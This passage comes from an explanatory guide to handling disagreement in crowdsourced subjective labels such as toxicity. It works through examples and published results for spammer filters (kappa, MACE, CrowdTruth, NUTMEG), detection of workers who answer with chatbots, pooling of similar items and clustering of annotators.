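Many requesters also remove people who disagree too often with the rest. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality, another subjective property, in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*. The makers of three datasets excluded annotators who were inconsistent with their fellow annotators, and the makers of 18 selected annotators for their consistency with experts.

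Suppose a majority vote labels 20 of 100 comments toxic, and three of the annotators rated all 100. The first is a spammer who always answers "not toxic". The second is honest but stricter than most people, and flags all 20 of those comments and 25 more. The third is also honest but objects to different things, and flags 3 of the 20 and 17 others.

| Annotator | Comments flagged | Agreement with the majority | Cohen's kappa |
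|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Strict | 45 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Objects to different things | 20 | 66% | -0.06 |

A requester who removes everyone below 78% agreement would keep the spammer and lose both honest annotators. Kappa corrects part of this problem. The spammer's chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.80, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the strict annotator, chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.53, so kappa is (0.75 - 0.53) / (1 - 0.53), or 0.47.

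Kappa corrects for how often people use each answer, so it can protect an annotator with a lower threshold for toxicity, but not the one who objects to different things, whose score is lower than the spammer's. A member of a small group who recognises slurs that others miss, and doesn't mind swearing that bothers others, could easily score this low.

Agreement filters also don't indicate when to stop removing annotators. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the worst outlier always improves overall agreement, until only one annotator remains and agreement is trivially perfect.

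### MACE

Hovy and colleagues' alternative is MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene. It rests on a simplified account of how ratings come about, known as a *generative story*:

1. Every item has one true label. Before any ratings come in, all labels are equally likely.
2. Each time annotator j rates an item, they are either trying or spamming. They try with probability θ_j, which is their *competence*.
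3. An annotator who is trying always gives the true label.
4. An annotator who is spamming ignores the item and picks an answer according to a personal habit, such as "not toxic" every time or each answer half the time.

As in Dawid and Skene's model, the computer alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators, here their competences and habits, until the estimates settle. The version that worked best also included the expectation that most people try either nearly all the time or hardly ever.

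On three language tasks with answers supplied by experts, MACE's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the share of items they got right at 0.90 or 0.91. Raw agreement correlated with that share at between 0.73 and 0.81. Kappa did so at 0.70 and 0.80 on two of the tasks, but at only 0.13 on the third, where almost everyone correctly gave the same few answers. MACE's results are impressive, but all three tasks had right answers, so they don't show how well it works on subjective judgements.

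The story leaves no room for sincere disagreement. Anyone who is trying gives the true label, so every other answer must come from a moment of spamming. To see the effect on the three annotators in the table, treat the majority labels as true (MACE would normally estimate them). With two possible answers, the best estimate of competence is then

$$\theta = P(\text{says “toxic”} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{says “toxic”} \mid \text{not toxic})$$

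or zero if the difference is negative. The spammer's competence is 0 - 0 = 0, as it should be. The strict annotator's is 1 - 25/80 = 0.69, which means that MACE explains the 25 extra flags by assuming that this person stops reading on 31% of comments and clicks "toxic". For the annotator who objects to different things, the difference is 3/20 - 17/80, which is below zero. MACE therefore can't distinguish this person from the spammer.

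Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to give unreliable annotators less weight rather than discard them. Later researchers have also used MACE's competence score as a cut-off for removing people. Both uses reduce dissenters' influence on subjective items, but a requester who only reweights the ratings can later undo the reweighting.

### CrowdTruth

CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed as part of their case against the single correct answer, tries to be fairer to people who disagree about unclear items. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, describe its current scores. The worker score takes five steps:

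1. Write each rating as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for the chosen answer.
2. Measure how similar each worker's ratings are to those of every other worker on the same items, and take the average.
3. Measure how similar the worker's ratings are to the combined ratings of everyone else on each item, and take the average.
4. Multiply the two averages to get the worker's score, which runs from 0 to 1.
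5. Repeat the calculation, giving more weight to items on which workers agree, to workers with high scores and to answers that workers use consistently, until the scores stop changing.

The weighting in the last step is meant to protect dissenters. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives two examples. If 19 of 20 workers choose one answer, the remaining worker is penalized heavily for choosing another. If the workers split evenly over ten possible answers, nobody is penalized much, because the item itself is unclear.

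The protection is much weaker when a question has only two answers, as toxicity questions often do. In the first round, an item's weight is the share of pairs of workers who agree on it. With ten workers, a unanimous comment has a weight of 1, a nine-to-one split 0.80, and a five-to-five split 0.44. Disagreeing about the most divisive comment possible therefore still counts against a worker nearly half as much as disagreeing about a clear one, and each disagreement counts more when the minority is smaller.

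Suppose three of ten workers call every comment toxic and the other seven call none toxic. Each of the three agrees with two of the other nine workers, so their average similarity to the others is 0.22. Their similarity to the combined ratings is 0.27, so their first score is 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06. Each of the other seven scores 0.67 × 0.89 = 0.60. Later rounds widen the gap, because ratings from low-scoring workers count for less. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that the worker-to-worker similarities can reveal groups of like-minded people, but a requester who looks only at the final score will mistake the three like-minded workers for bad ones.

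### Tests on known spammers

To find out whom these filters remove, researchers need a dataset that includes the spammers and records who they were. Most requesters delete that information. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two.

| | DICES-350 | Survey of crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety of chatbot conversations | Opinions about working on Mechanical Turk |
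| Items | 350 | 16 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 7 |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Judged to be spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

Every annotator answered every item. The teams that built the datasets had identified the spammers from several kinds of evidence, including manual checks and attention checks. Fleisig and colleagues scored all the annotators with MACE, CrowdTruth and each person's average kappa with the others, and used random scores for comparison. They then removed annotators one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured the results after each removal.

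They first checked how accurately each filter separated spammers from honest annotators. Removing nobody is right about 85% of the people in DICES-350, since 104 of the 123 were honest, and a filter beats that figure only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. MACE and kappa did so when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They were most accurate at 2–4%, or at most five people, which left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more people. In the survey of crowd workers, no filter beat removing nobody at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed at each cut-off were honest.

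All three filters also generally reduced the average entropy of the label distributions, CrowdTruth most of all, which made people seem to agree more than they did. Fleisig and colleagues also measured the difference between each item's average rating after filtering and its average among the annotators who were not spammers. In the survey, this difference changed little while the filters removed under 5% of people, and increased after that. In DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased it much faster than the other two filters did. The researchers conclude that requesters who filter by rating behaviour should remove fewer than 5% of annotators.

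The filters did poorly because they rely on wrong assumptions about how spammers behave. Most spammers in both datasets had scores and answer patterns well within the range of honest annotators. The few who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time. Honest annotators vary their answers because the items vary, so on a subjective task the spammers who can be detected are often the most predictable annotators.

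Tests with simulated spammers confirmed this. When Fleisig and colleagues added annotators who answered at random, all three filters found them easily. When they added annotators who always gave the dataset's most common answer, only MACE found them, and only in DICES-350. In the survey, the same answer was the most common one for most questions, so MACE rated annotators who always gave it as perfectly competent.

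Kappa's failure on these fixed spammers is surprising, since the spammer in the worked example had a kappa of 0. It possibly failed because the simulation contained many identical spammers. When two people both give the same single answer to every item, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. If the software counts that as perfect agreement, the spammers raise each other's averages. Kappa did much better with the real spammers in DICES-350, but a requester who uses it should still check separately for people who rarely change their answer.

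Two datasets are too few to treat 5% as a rule. Some of the listed spammers whose ratings looked ordinary may also have been honest people who failed a check. If so, the filters missed fewer spammers than reported, but the requesters had already removed honest people by other means.

CrowdTruth did better in an earlier test by Balayn and Bozzon, who applied it to the Wikipedia toxicity data with the answers merged into toxic and not toxic. The lowest-scoring workers had given random labels, and the highest-scoring workers had given mostly valid ones. Among workers with scores in between, CrowdTruth couldn't separate people who made occasional mistakes from people with valid minority views, but this affected only 2.33% of workers, or about 80 people. Removing them made no visible difference to how often the remaining workers disagreed with the majority, so the researchers considered the method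 good enough for the time being.

The two studies measured different things. Balayn and Bozzon had no list of known spammers, only their own manual checks of 60 workers with extreme scores, so they couldn't count how many spammers CrowdTruth missed. Their material was also easier, because a worker who clicks at random stands out more among mostly harmless Wikipedia comments than among the provocative conversations in DICES-350. CrowdTruth may be adequate for finding random clickers in a large set of mostly clear comments, but the evidence is against using it on a set chosen for being contentious.

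### NUTMEG: one true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE by assuming that every item has a separate true label for each group of annotators, such as women and men or different age groups. An annotator who is trying gives their own group's label, while one who is spamming follows a personal habit, as in MACE. If most members of a small group call a comment toxic and everyone else calls it harmless, NUTMEG can record both labels as true, whereas MACE would lower its competence estimates for everyone in the small group.

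The researchers tested this in a simulation with 500 items and 150 artificial annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. The groups held opposite views on some items. Each annotator also spammed, or answered at random, at their own rate. Every item received five ratings, and the researchers varied the share of divisive items and the amount of spam.

As divisive items became more common, majority vote, MACE, Dawid and Skene's model and two related methods got more and more of the minority's labels wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of them without losing much accuracy for the majority. The average correlation between annotators' estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE.

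NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had fewer minority ratings to use. With five random ratings per item and a 20% minority, a third of items have no minority rating at all and another 41% have exactly one. In a second simulation that varied the group's size, NUTMEG needed five ratings per item to get 92% of the labels right for a group that made up 30% of the pool, and more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so a small estimated difference isn't proof of a real one.

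Ivey and colleagues then tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They trained classifiers on the labels it inferred for groups defined by gender, age, race or education, and measured how well the predictions matched the label distributions of new annotators from the same groups. For politeness, these classifiers did better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE labels or separate ratings. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. After reading the offensive examples, the researchers concluded that people disagreed for individual reasons, such as different views on whether swearing in an encouraging message is offensive.

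That result shows the method's main weakness. NUTMEG assumes that all sincere annotators in a group give the same answer, so it treats a sincere annotator who disagrees with their own group as a spammer. Since demographics usually explain only a small part of the differences between annotators, most dissent is within groups. NUTMEG protects a minority only if the requester has guessed which attribute defines it. The simulation also favored the method in two ways, because its groups were unanimous and its spammers answered at random, which most of the detectable spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' data did not.

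### Asking annotators to explain

All the filters so far are for finding bad annotators. A requester can also try to find individual ratings that are errors and keep the annotator's other ratings. The obvious way to do this is to ask annotators to explain their ratings.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a two-round procedure for a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote an explanation for each label. Weeks later, they read the explanations, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

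In one case, two annotators answered "neither", one "implies" and one "contradicts". The two who answered "neither" stood by their reasons, but the other two withdrew theirs. The researchers therefore counted "implies" and "contradicts" as errors, even though another annotator had found the explanation for "contradicts" convincing. Under this rule, annotators decide whether their own labels are mistakes, so a lone dissenter who still holds the same view keeps their label, however many others reject it.

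The procedure is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. That is roughly five minutes per item, about ten times as long as a plain toxicity rating takes. It is practical for a small test set, or for the ratings of a few annotators whom another check has flagged. *EVADE* (2025) explores a less laborious version in which language models write and judge the explanations. For toxicity, a model would then decide which human reactions are reasonable, and it would be most likely to reject the views it represents worst.

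Explanations won't always show whether an unusual label is a mistake or a reasonable dissent. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, examined 300 crowd labels for the logical connection between two passages, such as cause or contrast. They looked for a justification for each label that no other worker had given to the same item.

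| Result | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one other worker | 35% |
| The text allows several readings | 31% |
| Difficult sentences or overlooked cues | 15% |
| No justification found | 11% |
| The design of the task got in the way | 8% |

Only about one in six of the labels that only one worker chose was clearly an error. The researchers add that ambiguity makes it hard to tell an error from a different reading. Two workers, for example, read the text but often chose "no relation" for difficult passages because they had no better way to report that they were unsure. From their ratings alone, they would seem to be answering out of habit, and a filter for repeated answers might remove them.

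### Workers who answer with a language model

Workers can now paste a comment into a chatbot and copy its answer, and the filters in this section are badly suited to catching workers who do this. Language models follow the instructions in attention checks. Their answers also tend to resemble one another, so agreement filters may rank workers who copy them among the best and remove workers who sincerely disagree.

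How common AI-assisted work is depends on where the requester recruits. The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their work on Prolific. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of assisted submissions could be higher, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT and about three-quarters of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be lower among workers overall, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

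About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, and slightly more than half involved opinions or other personal responses. Toxicity ratings are therefore vulnerable even though they require no writing. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers. Workers also risked little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly forbidden it.

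Language model use may be much more common on other platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected participants of using a language model if they both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using one. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance.

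Unusually fast completion may be a poor sign that someone used a language model. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen answers from language models in their data named it as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, although this difference was not statistically significant. A comprehension question worked better, with only 67% of suspected users answering correctly compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because people who have a language model write their answers click through the other questions themselves.

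Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting in a study on Mechanical Turk, but at least 27% of participants still seemed to have used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. A polite request not to use AI may be worth including. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who received one were suspected of using AI, compared with four of the 50 who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

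Programs that complete whole surveys without a person are a separate threat, and visual tests seem to stop most of them. In *DOT-BI*, 182 managers on Prolific were asked to find a hidden value in a moving image, and all but one succeeded, in about 11 seconds on average. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a video check, compared with only 17% of AI agents. Neither test stops a person from passing it and then asking a chatbot for the ratings.

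### A cautious procedure

Removing dissenters can distort the results more than keeping spammers. Suppose 5% of a pool always answer "not toxic" and 30% of the others find a certain comment toxic. If the requester keeps the spammers, the measured share is 0.95 × 30% = 28.5%, which is 1.5 points too low. Now suppose there are no spammers and 30% of the pool find the comment toxic, but the requester removes 5% of the pool, all of whom would have called the comment toxic. The measured share becomes 25/95, or 26.3%, which is 3.7 points too low. If the removed annotators were the only ones who recognised a particular slur, the measured share who object to it falls from 5% to zero. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for removing annotators than for keeping them.

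1. Write down the rules for removal before looking at any ratings, and pay everyone who completes the task. A requester who withholds pay from people with unusual ratings teaches workers to guess the majority's answer.
2. Give each annotator about ten test questions, half of them clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, and about ten repeated comments. Record the time spent on each comment and whether the annotator copied its text. Tell people that the page does this, ask them not to use AI, and ask at the end whether they did.
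3. Remove an annotator who fails the test questions and also shows one other sign of not reading. The other sign could be impossible speed, inconsistent repeats or nearly the same answer to everything. None of these is enough alone. In a batch of harmless comments, for instance, a careful annotator will also answer "not toxic" almost every time.
4. Use MACE or average kappa only to decide whose work to read. With 200 annotators, the lowest 5% is ten people. Look at their ratings of clear comments and ask them to explain a few of the disputed ones. If an explanation fits the comment, keep the annotator, even if nobody else agrees.
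5. Drop individual ratings that the annotator withdraws on a second look, rather than everything that person has done.
6. Compare the data before and after. If the filter has removed a much larger share of one demographic group than of the others, or has made disputed comments look settled, go back and read the removed ratings. This comparison can't show who was right, but it shows where an error would matter most.
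7. Keep the removed ratings in a separate file, with the reason for each removal. Fleisig and colleagues had to reject most of the datasets they considered because nobody had recorded the spammers or kept their ratings.

The spammer in the worked example would fail the test questions and give the same answer to every comment, so the third step would remove them. The two honest annotators would pass as long as the test comments were clear, and their low agreement with the majority would at most lead somebody to read their work. The procedure will miss spammers who take their time and get the clear comments right, and most people who use a chatbot carefully. Since a few workers account for most of the chatbot use, a requester who runs several studies can look for the same people across all of them.

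## Grouping similar items or similar annotators

*Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan, 2021) uses 2,000 tweets about jobs, each rated by ten people from a crowd of 1,185. The average annotator rated about 17 tweets, less than 1% of the total. Ten ratings are too few to estimate a tweet's label distribution precisely, and 17 are too few to show how an annotator tends to judge.

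A requester who can't buy more ratings can instead pool the ratings of similar items, which gives each label distribution more ratings, or those of similar annotators, which gives each point of view more. Someone who groups items assumes that people would divide in the same way over every item in the group, while someone who groups annotators assumes that everyone in the group would give much the same answers.

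### What pooling gains and loses

*Pooling* combines the ratings of similar items into one estimated label distribution and uses it for every item in the pool. Suppose four comments have five ratings each. Pooling them gives 20 ratings, so chance affects the estimate less, but all four comments get the same estimate even if the true share of people who find each one toxic differs. The table shows the typical error (the root-mean-square error) in the estimated share.

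| True toxic shares | Error with each comment's own ratings | Error with pooled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The true shares average 0.30 in both rows. In the top row, where the comments are similar, that average is only 0.05 away from each true share, a small error to accept for reducing the effect of chance. In the bottom row it is 0.20 away, and more ratings wouldn't reduce that error. A comment that offends half the crowd and one that offends a tenth would both seem to offend about 30%.

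The same calculation works for any pool. Let m be the number of comments, K the number of ratings for each, w the average of p(1 - p), and d the standard deviation of the true shares. The average squared errors are

$$\text{own ratings: } \frac{w}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled ratings: } \frac{w}{mK} + d^2$$

With four comments, five ratings each and w = 0.2, pooling helps as long as d is below about 0.17. With 100 ratings each, that limit falls to about 0.04, and pooling would make the estimates worse even for the similar comments in the top row. Pooling is therefore useful when ratings are sparse, and a requester with plenty of ratings per item should estimate each item separately.

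### Finding similar items from their ratings

The requester doesn't know the true shares, so something else has to indicate which items are similar. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, use the ratings themselves. A 2019 method by Tong Liu and colleagues had sorted items into a limited number of clusters, on the theory that a question allows only a few interpretations of any item. The 2020 method drops the idea of separate clusters and gives every item its own pool:

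1. Calculate each item's label distribution from its own ratings.
2. Measure the distance between every two distributions.
3. For each item, find all the items within a fixed distance r, called the neighbourhood radius.
4. Combine the ratings of those neighbours with the item's own, and use the result as the item's new label distribution.
5. Train a model to predict the new distributions.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

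$$KL(P \| Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where P and Q are the two distributions and the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. If one of five annotators called one comment toxic and two of five called another toxic, the divergence is 0.13 bits. If nobody called the second comment toxic, it is infinite, unless the software replaces zeros with small numbers. The choice of small number then affects which items count as neighbours, so a radius from one project can't simply be reused in another.

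Choosing the radius is difficult because five ratings per item don't reliably show which items are similar. Two comments that each offend 30% of people will get the same number of toxic ratings out of five only 27% of the time. A radius that includes only items with identical ratings doesn't change the estimate, because averaging identical distributions gives the same distribution. The method can improve an estimate only by including items whose ratings differ but which people in general would judge similarly.

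Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan planned to choose the radius with a statistical test. They would generate 1,000 artificial sets of ratings from each pooling and check whether the real ratings resembled them. But the real ratings often fitted better or worse than all the artificial ones, so the test couldn't rank the options. They instead measured how far the real data fell from the artificial data, and picked the radius at which the curve of that distance against radius bent.

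They tested the method on three questions about the job tweets, on photographs of natural scenes, and on images of facial expressions. The table gives the median pool size and the KL divergence between a neural network's predictions and the labels used to test it.

| Label set | Ratings per item | Median pool | Trained on raw labels | Trained on pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: point of view | 10 | 875 of 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.03 |
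| Tweets: employment status | 10 | 645 of 1,000 | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| Tweets: job changes | 10 | 293 of 1,000 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| Natural scenes | 10 | 265 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Facial expressions | 23 | 1,250 of 1,250 | 0.08 | 1.05 |

The improvement on the first four label sets looks enormous partly because the researchers tested the networks trained on pooled labels against pooled labels, which made the test easier. On the question about point of view, the typical pool contained seven-eighths of the training tweets, so most tweets had nearly the same label distribution, and a network could score well while making little use of the text.

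The problem was extreme for the facial expressions. Each image's pool was the entire training set, so every image received the same distribution. The network then predicted each image's most common expression perfectly, because it was the same for every image.

### Finding similar items from their text

Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, extended pooling to use the posts' text. Their method, CrowdOpinion, represents each post as a list of 384 numbers that capture its meaning and appends the post's label distribution. A weight sets how much the text counts in grouping posts, from 0 (ratings alone) to 1 (text alone). CrowdOpinion then trains a network on the pooled distributions, as before.

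This time the researchers compared the predictions with each post's own ratings, which is a fairer test. They used 2,000 posts from each source. The figures for pooled labels are the best results from several clustering methods, and lower figures are better.

| Label set | Ratings per item | Raw labels | Pools from ratings only | Pools using text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reactions | 862 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
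| Reddit emotions | 4 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Tweets: point of view | 10 | 1.09 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Tweets: employment status | 10 | 1.09 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tweets: job changes | 10 | 1.46 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Whether a post means to offend | 3 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Pooling still helped on the job tweets, though much less than the earlier results suggested. On the question closest to toxicity, whether the writer meant to offend, pooling by ratings made almost no difference, and the best pools that used text did worse than no pooling. A requester would most want pooling to work on that dataset because it has only three ratings per post.

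The Facebook result raises doubts about why pooling helps. Those posts have hundreds of reactions each, so pooling can't have improved the predictions by making up for a shortage of ratings. It may have helped by making the network less confident. If people split evenly between two answers and a network gives one of them a probability of 99%, the KL divergence is about 1.6, compared with less than 0.1 for a network that says 70%. Any method that makes predictions less confident can therefore improve the average score. The experiment didn't include a simple baseline, such as predicting the dataset's average distribution for every post, to show how much of the gain comes from lower confidence alone.

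Average scores also hide large errors on individual posts. One Facebook post described the search for a child who had been taken into the water, and 795 people reacted with "sad". A network trained on pools formed from ratings alone predicted that "sad" would make up 0.91 of the reactions. When the pools were formed from both ratings and text, the prediction fell to 0.165 or 0.126, depending on how the two were weighted. The ratings already showed clearly how people felt about this post, but using text pooled them with different reactions to similarly worded posts.

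Grouping comments by similar text can be even more misleading when offence depends on one word. A coded slur is often an ordinary word, so a comment that contains it may look like harmless comments about food or animals. Pooling the ratings of these comments would dilute the few ratings from people who recognised the slur.

Pooling can also add answers that nobody gave. Three annotators rated an offensive joke about a mental illness. Two thought the writer probably meant to offend and one thought not, but CrowdOpinion also gave weight to "intended", which none of them had chosen. Weerasooriya and colleagues consider the prediction reasonable because people who post such jokes can always deny their intent. They may be right. If 20% of a crowd would choose an answer, a sample of three annotators will miss it about half the time. But the added answer is a prediction based on other jokes, and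 only more ratings of this one can confirm it.

### Checking a pool

Clear warning signs in pooling include a pool that contains most of the dataset, a model that suddenly becomes almost perfect when tested on pooled labels, and large changes to items with many ratings. A requester who pools a sparse dataset should include some of these heavily rated items and check how pooling changes them.

A close match between a pool's combined ratings and each item's own ratings proves little. The match would be perfect if every pool held only one item, and a method that groups items by similar ratings will produce pools whose items have similar ratings.

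Collecting new ratings is a better test of pooling. At 12.5 cents each, 25 more ratings for each of 50 randomly chosen comments cost about $156. The requester can then compare each comment's toxic share in the new ratings with its earlier pooled estimate and with the share from its original ratings. For the similar comments in the first table, the pooled estimate would typically differ from the new share by 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the original ratings, so pooling would help. For the dissimilar comments, the differences would be 0.24 and 0.20, so pooling would make the estimates worse.

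If the requester can't afford new ratings, they can hide one rating per item before pooling and test which estimate predicts it better. The test needs many items because a single rating is a noisy measure of opinion.

A pooled label distribution, like any other, doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. To find out, the requester has to group similar annotators (the columns of the table) instead of similar items (the rows).

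### Schools of thought

One reason to group annotators is that a task may have several reasonable interpretations. Tian and Zhu's 2012 paper, *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, proposed a model of workers' reliability on subjective questions. The model allows workers to form groups, called *schools of thought*, around several reasonable answers.

In *Parting Crowds*, Kairam and Heer (2016) looked for such groups among workers marking entities in Wikipedia articles and tweets, a task that seems to have right answers. Their procedure, *crowd-parting*, separates workers by shared patterns in their answers. They found subgroups that differed systematically from the expert labels, and no subgroup was centred on the experts. A requester who kept only the workers closest to the experts would therefore have removed valid readings of the instructions.

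The groups can be useful before the main data collection. In a pilot, they might show that some workers always mark quoted insults as toxic and others never do, which is hard to notice in individual ratings.

A worker may belong to different schools on different items. *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling*, by Tian and Zhu (a different Tian), assumes that items fall into hidden classes and that a worker's behaviour can change from one class to another. For toxicity, such a model could represent someone who is strict about slurs but relaxed about swearing.

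### Clustering annotators by agreement

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) developed a simple way to find groups in existing datasets. It needs only anonymous annotator identifiers, whereas NUTMEG requires the requester to know each annotator's demographic or other group.

1. Arrange the ratings in a table, with blanks wherever an annotator didn't rate an item.
2. For each pair of annotators, take the items both rated and calculate Cohen's kappa. (For tasks that allow several labels at once, use the overlap between the two sets of labels.)
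3. Turn agreement into distance by subtracting it from 1, so that a kappa of 0.7 becomes a distance of 0.3.
4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the annotators into a chosen number of clusters.
5. Within each cluster, take a majority vote on each item. If it is tied, ask another annotator to break the tie.
6. Train a model to predict each cluster's label, then combine the predictions by majority vote.

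Eleven annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets in a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, and each tweet received at least three ratings. The method grouped the annotators into two clusters of three and one of five. Training on clusters helps when some annotators have rated few items. One person had rated 7,982 of these tweets and another only 676, too few to train a good model of that person alone.

Belay and colleagues used 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. They clustered annotators in only 15 of the datasets. In the other 25, the same few people had rated every item, so each annotator counted as a cluster.

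The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for the 15 datasets. The researchers trained models in three ways: a separate model for each annotator or cluster, one model with a yes-or-no output for each, and one model with a separate output layer for each. A model trained on majority labels averaged 53.

| Type of model | One output per annotator | One output per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 52 | 61 |
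| Shared model, yes-or-no outputs | 55 | 65 |
| Shared model, separate output layers | 57 | 64 |

With each type of model, clusters did better than individual annotators on 11 of the 15 datasets. The advantage over majority labels is less certain, because some of the majority-label models seem to have learned almost nothing. On Mozambican Portuguese tweets, 66% of which were neutral, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as a model that always answered "neutral" would. The majority-label models for Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech also scored about the same as a constant answer would. Leaving out these three datasets roughly halves the average advantage of clustering over majority labels.

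Clustering also reduces computation, which matters mainly for large crowds. Training all 11 models for the Nigerian Pidgin annotators took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Other public datasets have more than 8,000 annotators, and training a separate model for each annotator would be impractical.

### Whether the clusters represent points of view

Belay and colleagues base the number of clusters on the smallest number of ratings that any item received, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties in the final vote. Neither criterion reflects how many points of view exist. Their method grouped the 82 annotators of the Reddit emotion data into three clusters, but would have grouped them into five if every comment had received five ratings. K-means doesn't correct this, since it always returns as many clusters as the user requests.

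The rule also doesn't ensure that every item has labels from every cluster. Of the 11,207 Nigerian Pidgin tweets used in training, the three clusters had labels for 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266. The smallest cluster had no labels for almost nine in ten tweets, so a model has little chance to learn that cluster's view, even if it is distinct.

Another problem is that kappa is imprecise when two annotators have labelled few of the same comments. Suppose two people have a kappa of about 0.38, like the pair in the earlier worked example. With 100 comments in common, the standard error of that kappa is about 0.13. With 20 in common it is about 0.28, so a pair with ordinary agreement could easily appear to agree closely or only at chance level. K-means treats both estimates as equally precise.

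In a large crowd, many pairs of annotators have no items in common. If the requester had assigned the job tweets at random, two average workers would have shared about 0.14 tweets per question. Belay and colleagues leave the problem of annotators without shared items open.

Weerasoriya and colleagues group both items and annotators, assuming that each item belongs to a hidden item group, each annotator belongs to a hidden annotator group, and a rating depends only on the combination of the two. With ten item groups and three annotator groups, the model would estimate 30 label distributions from the 20,000 ratings, an average of 667 ratings for each. Two annotators who never saw the same tweet can still be placed in the same group if they responded alike to similar tweets. However, the model requires more assumptions, including that items and annotators are matched at random, which fails if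 workers choose comments that interest them or skip those that upset them.

*DisCo*, a 2023 successor, jointly predicts a single response, an item's label distribution and the distribution across the population, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models that preserve disagreement. *DisCo* averages over annotators when it makes a prediction, so it can estimate how a crowd would divide over an item that nobody has rated.

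Annotators can also seem to disagree when one of them has skipped many items. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three people who labelled emotions in 1,677 passages from a novel. One of them had labelled only 184 passages. This person's agreement with the other two, measured by F1, was about 0.08 across the whole book but between 0.38 and 0.39 on the passages this person had labelled. Those passages may have been easier, because the other two annotators also agreed more on them, but most of the apparent disagreement came from blanks. Software that fills blanks with "no emotion" or "not toxic" before clustering could group annotators together only because they skipped many items.

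The most serious limitation is that the F1 scores measure only agreement with the majority label. Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with that label. An annotator with an unusual view can be outvoted within their cluster or, if the cluster shares their view, by the other two clusters. A method could therefore predict a minority cluster's labels perfectly without improving its score. The results show that clustering can help a model predict the majority label, but not that it preserves other views.

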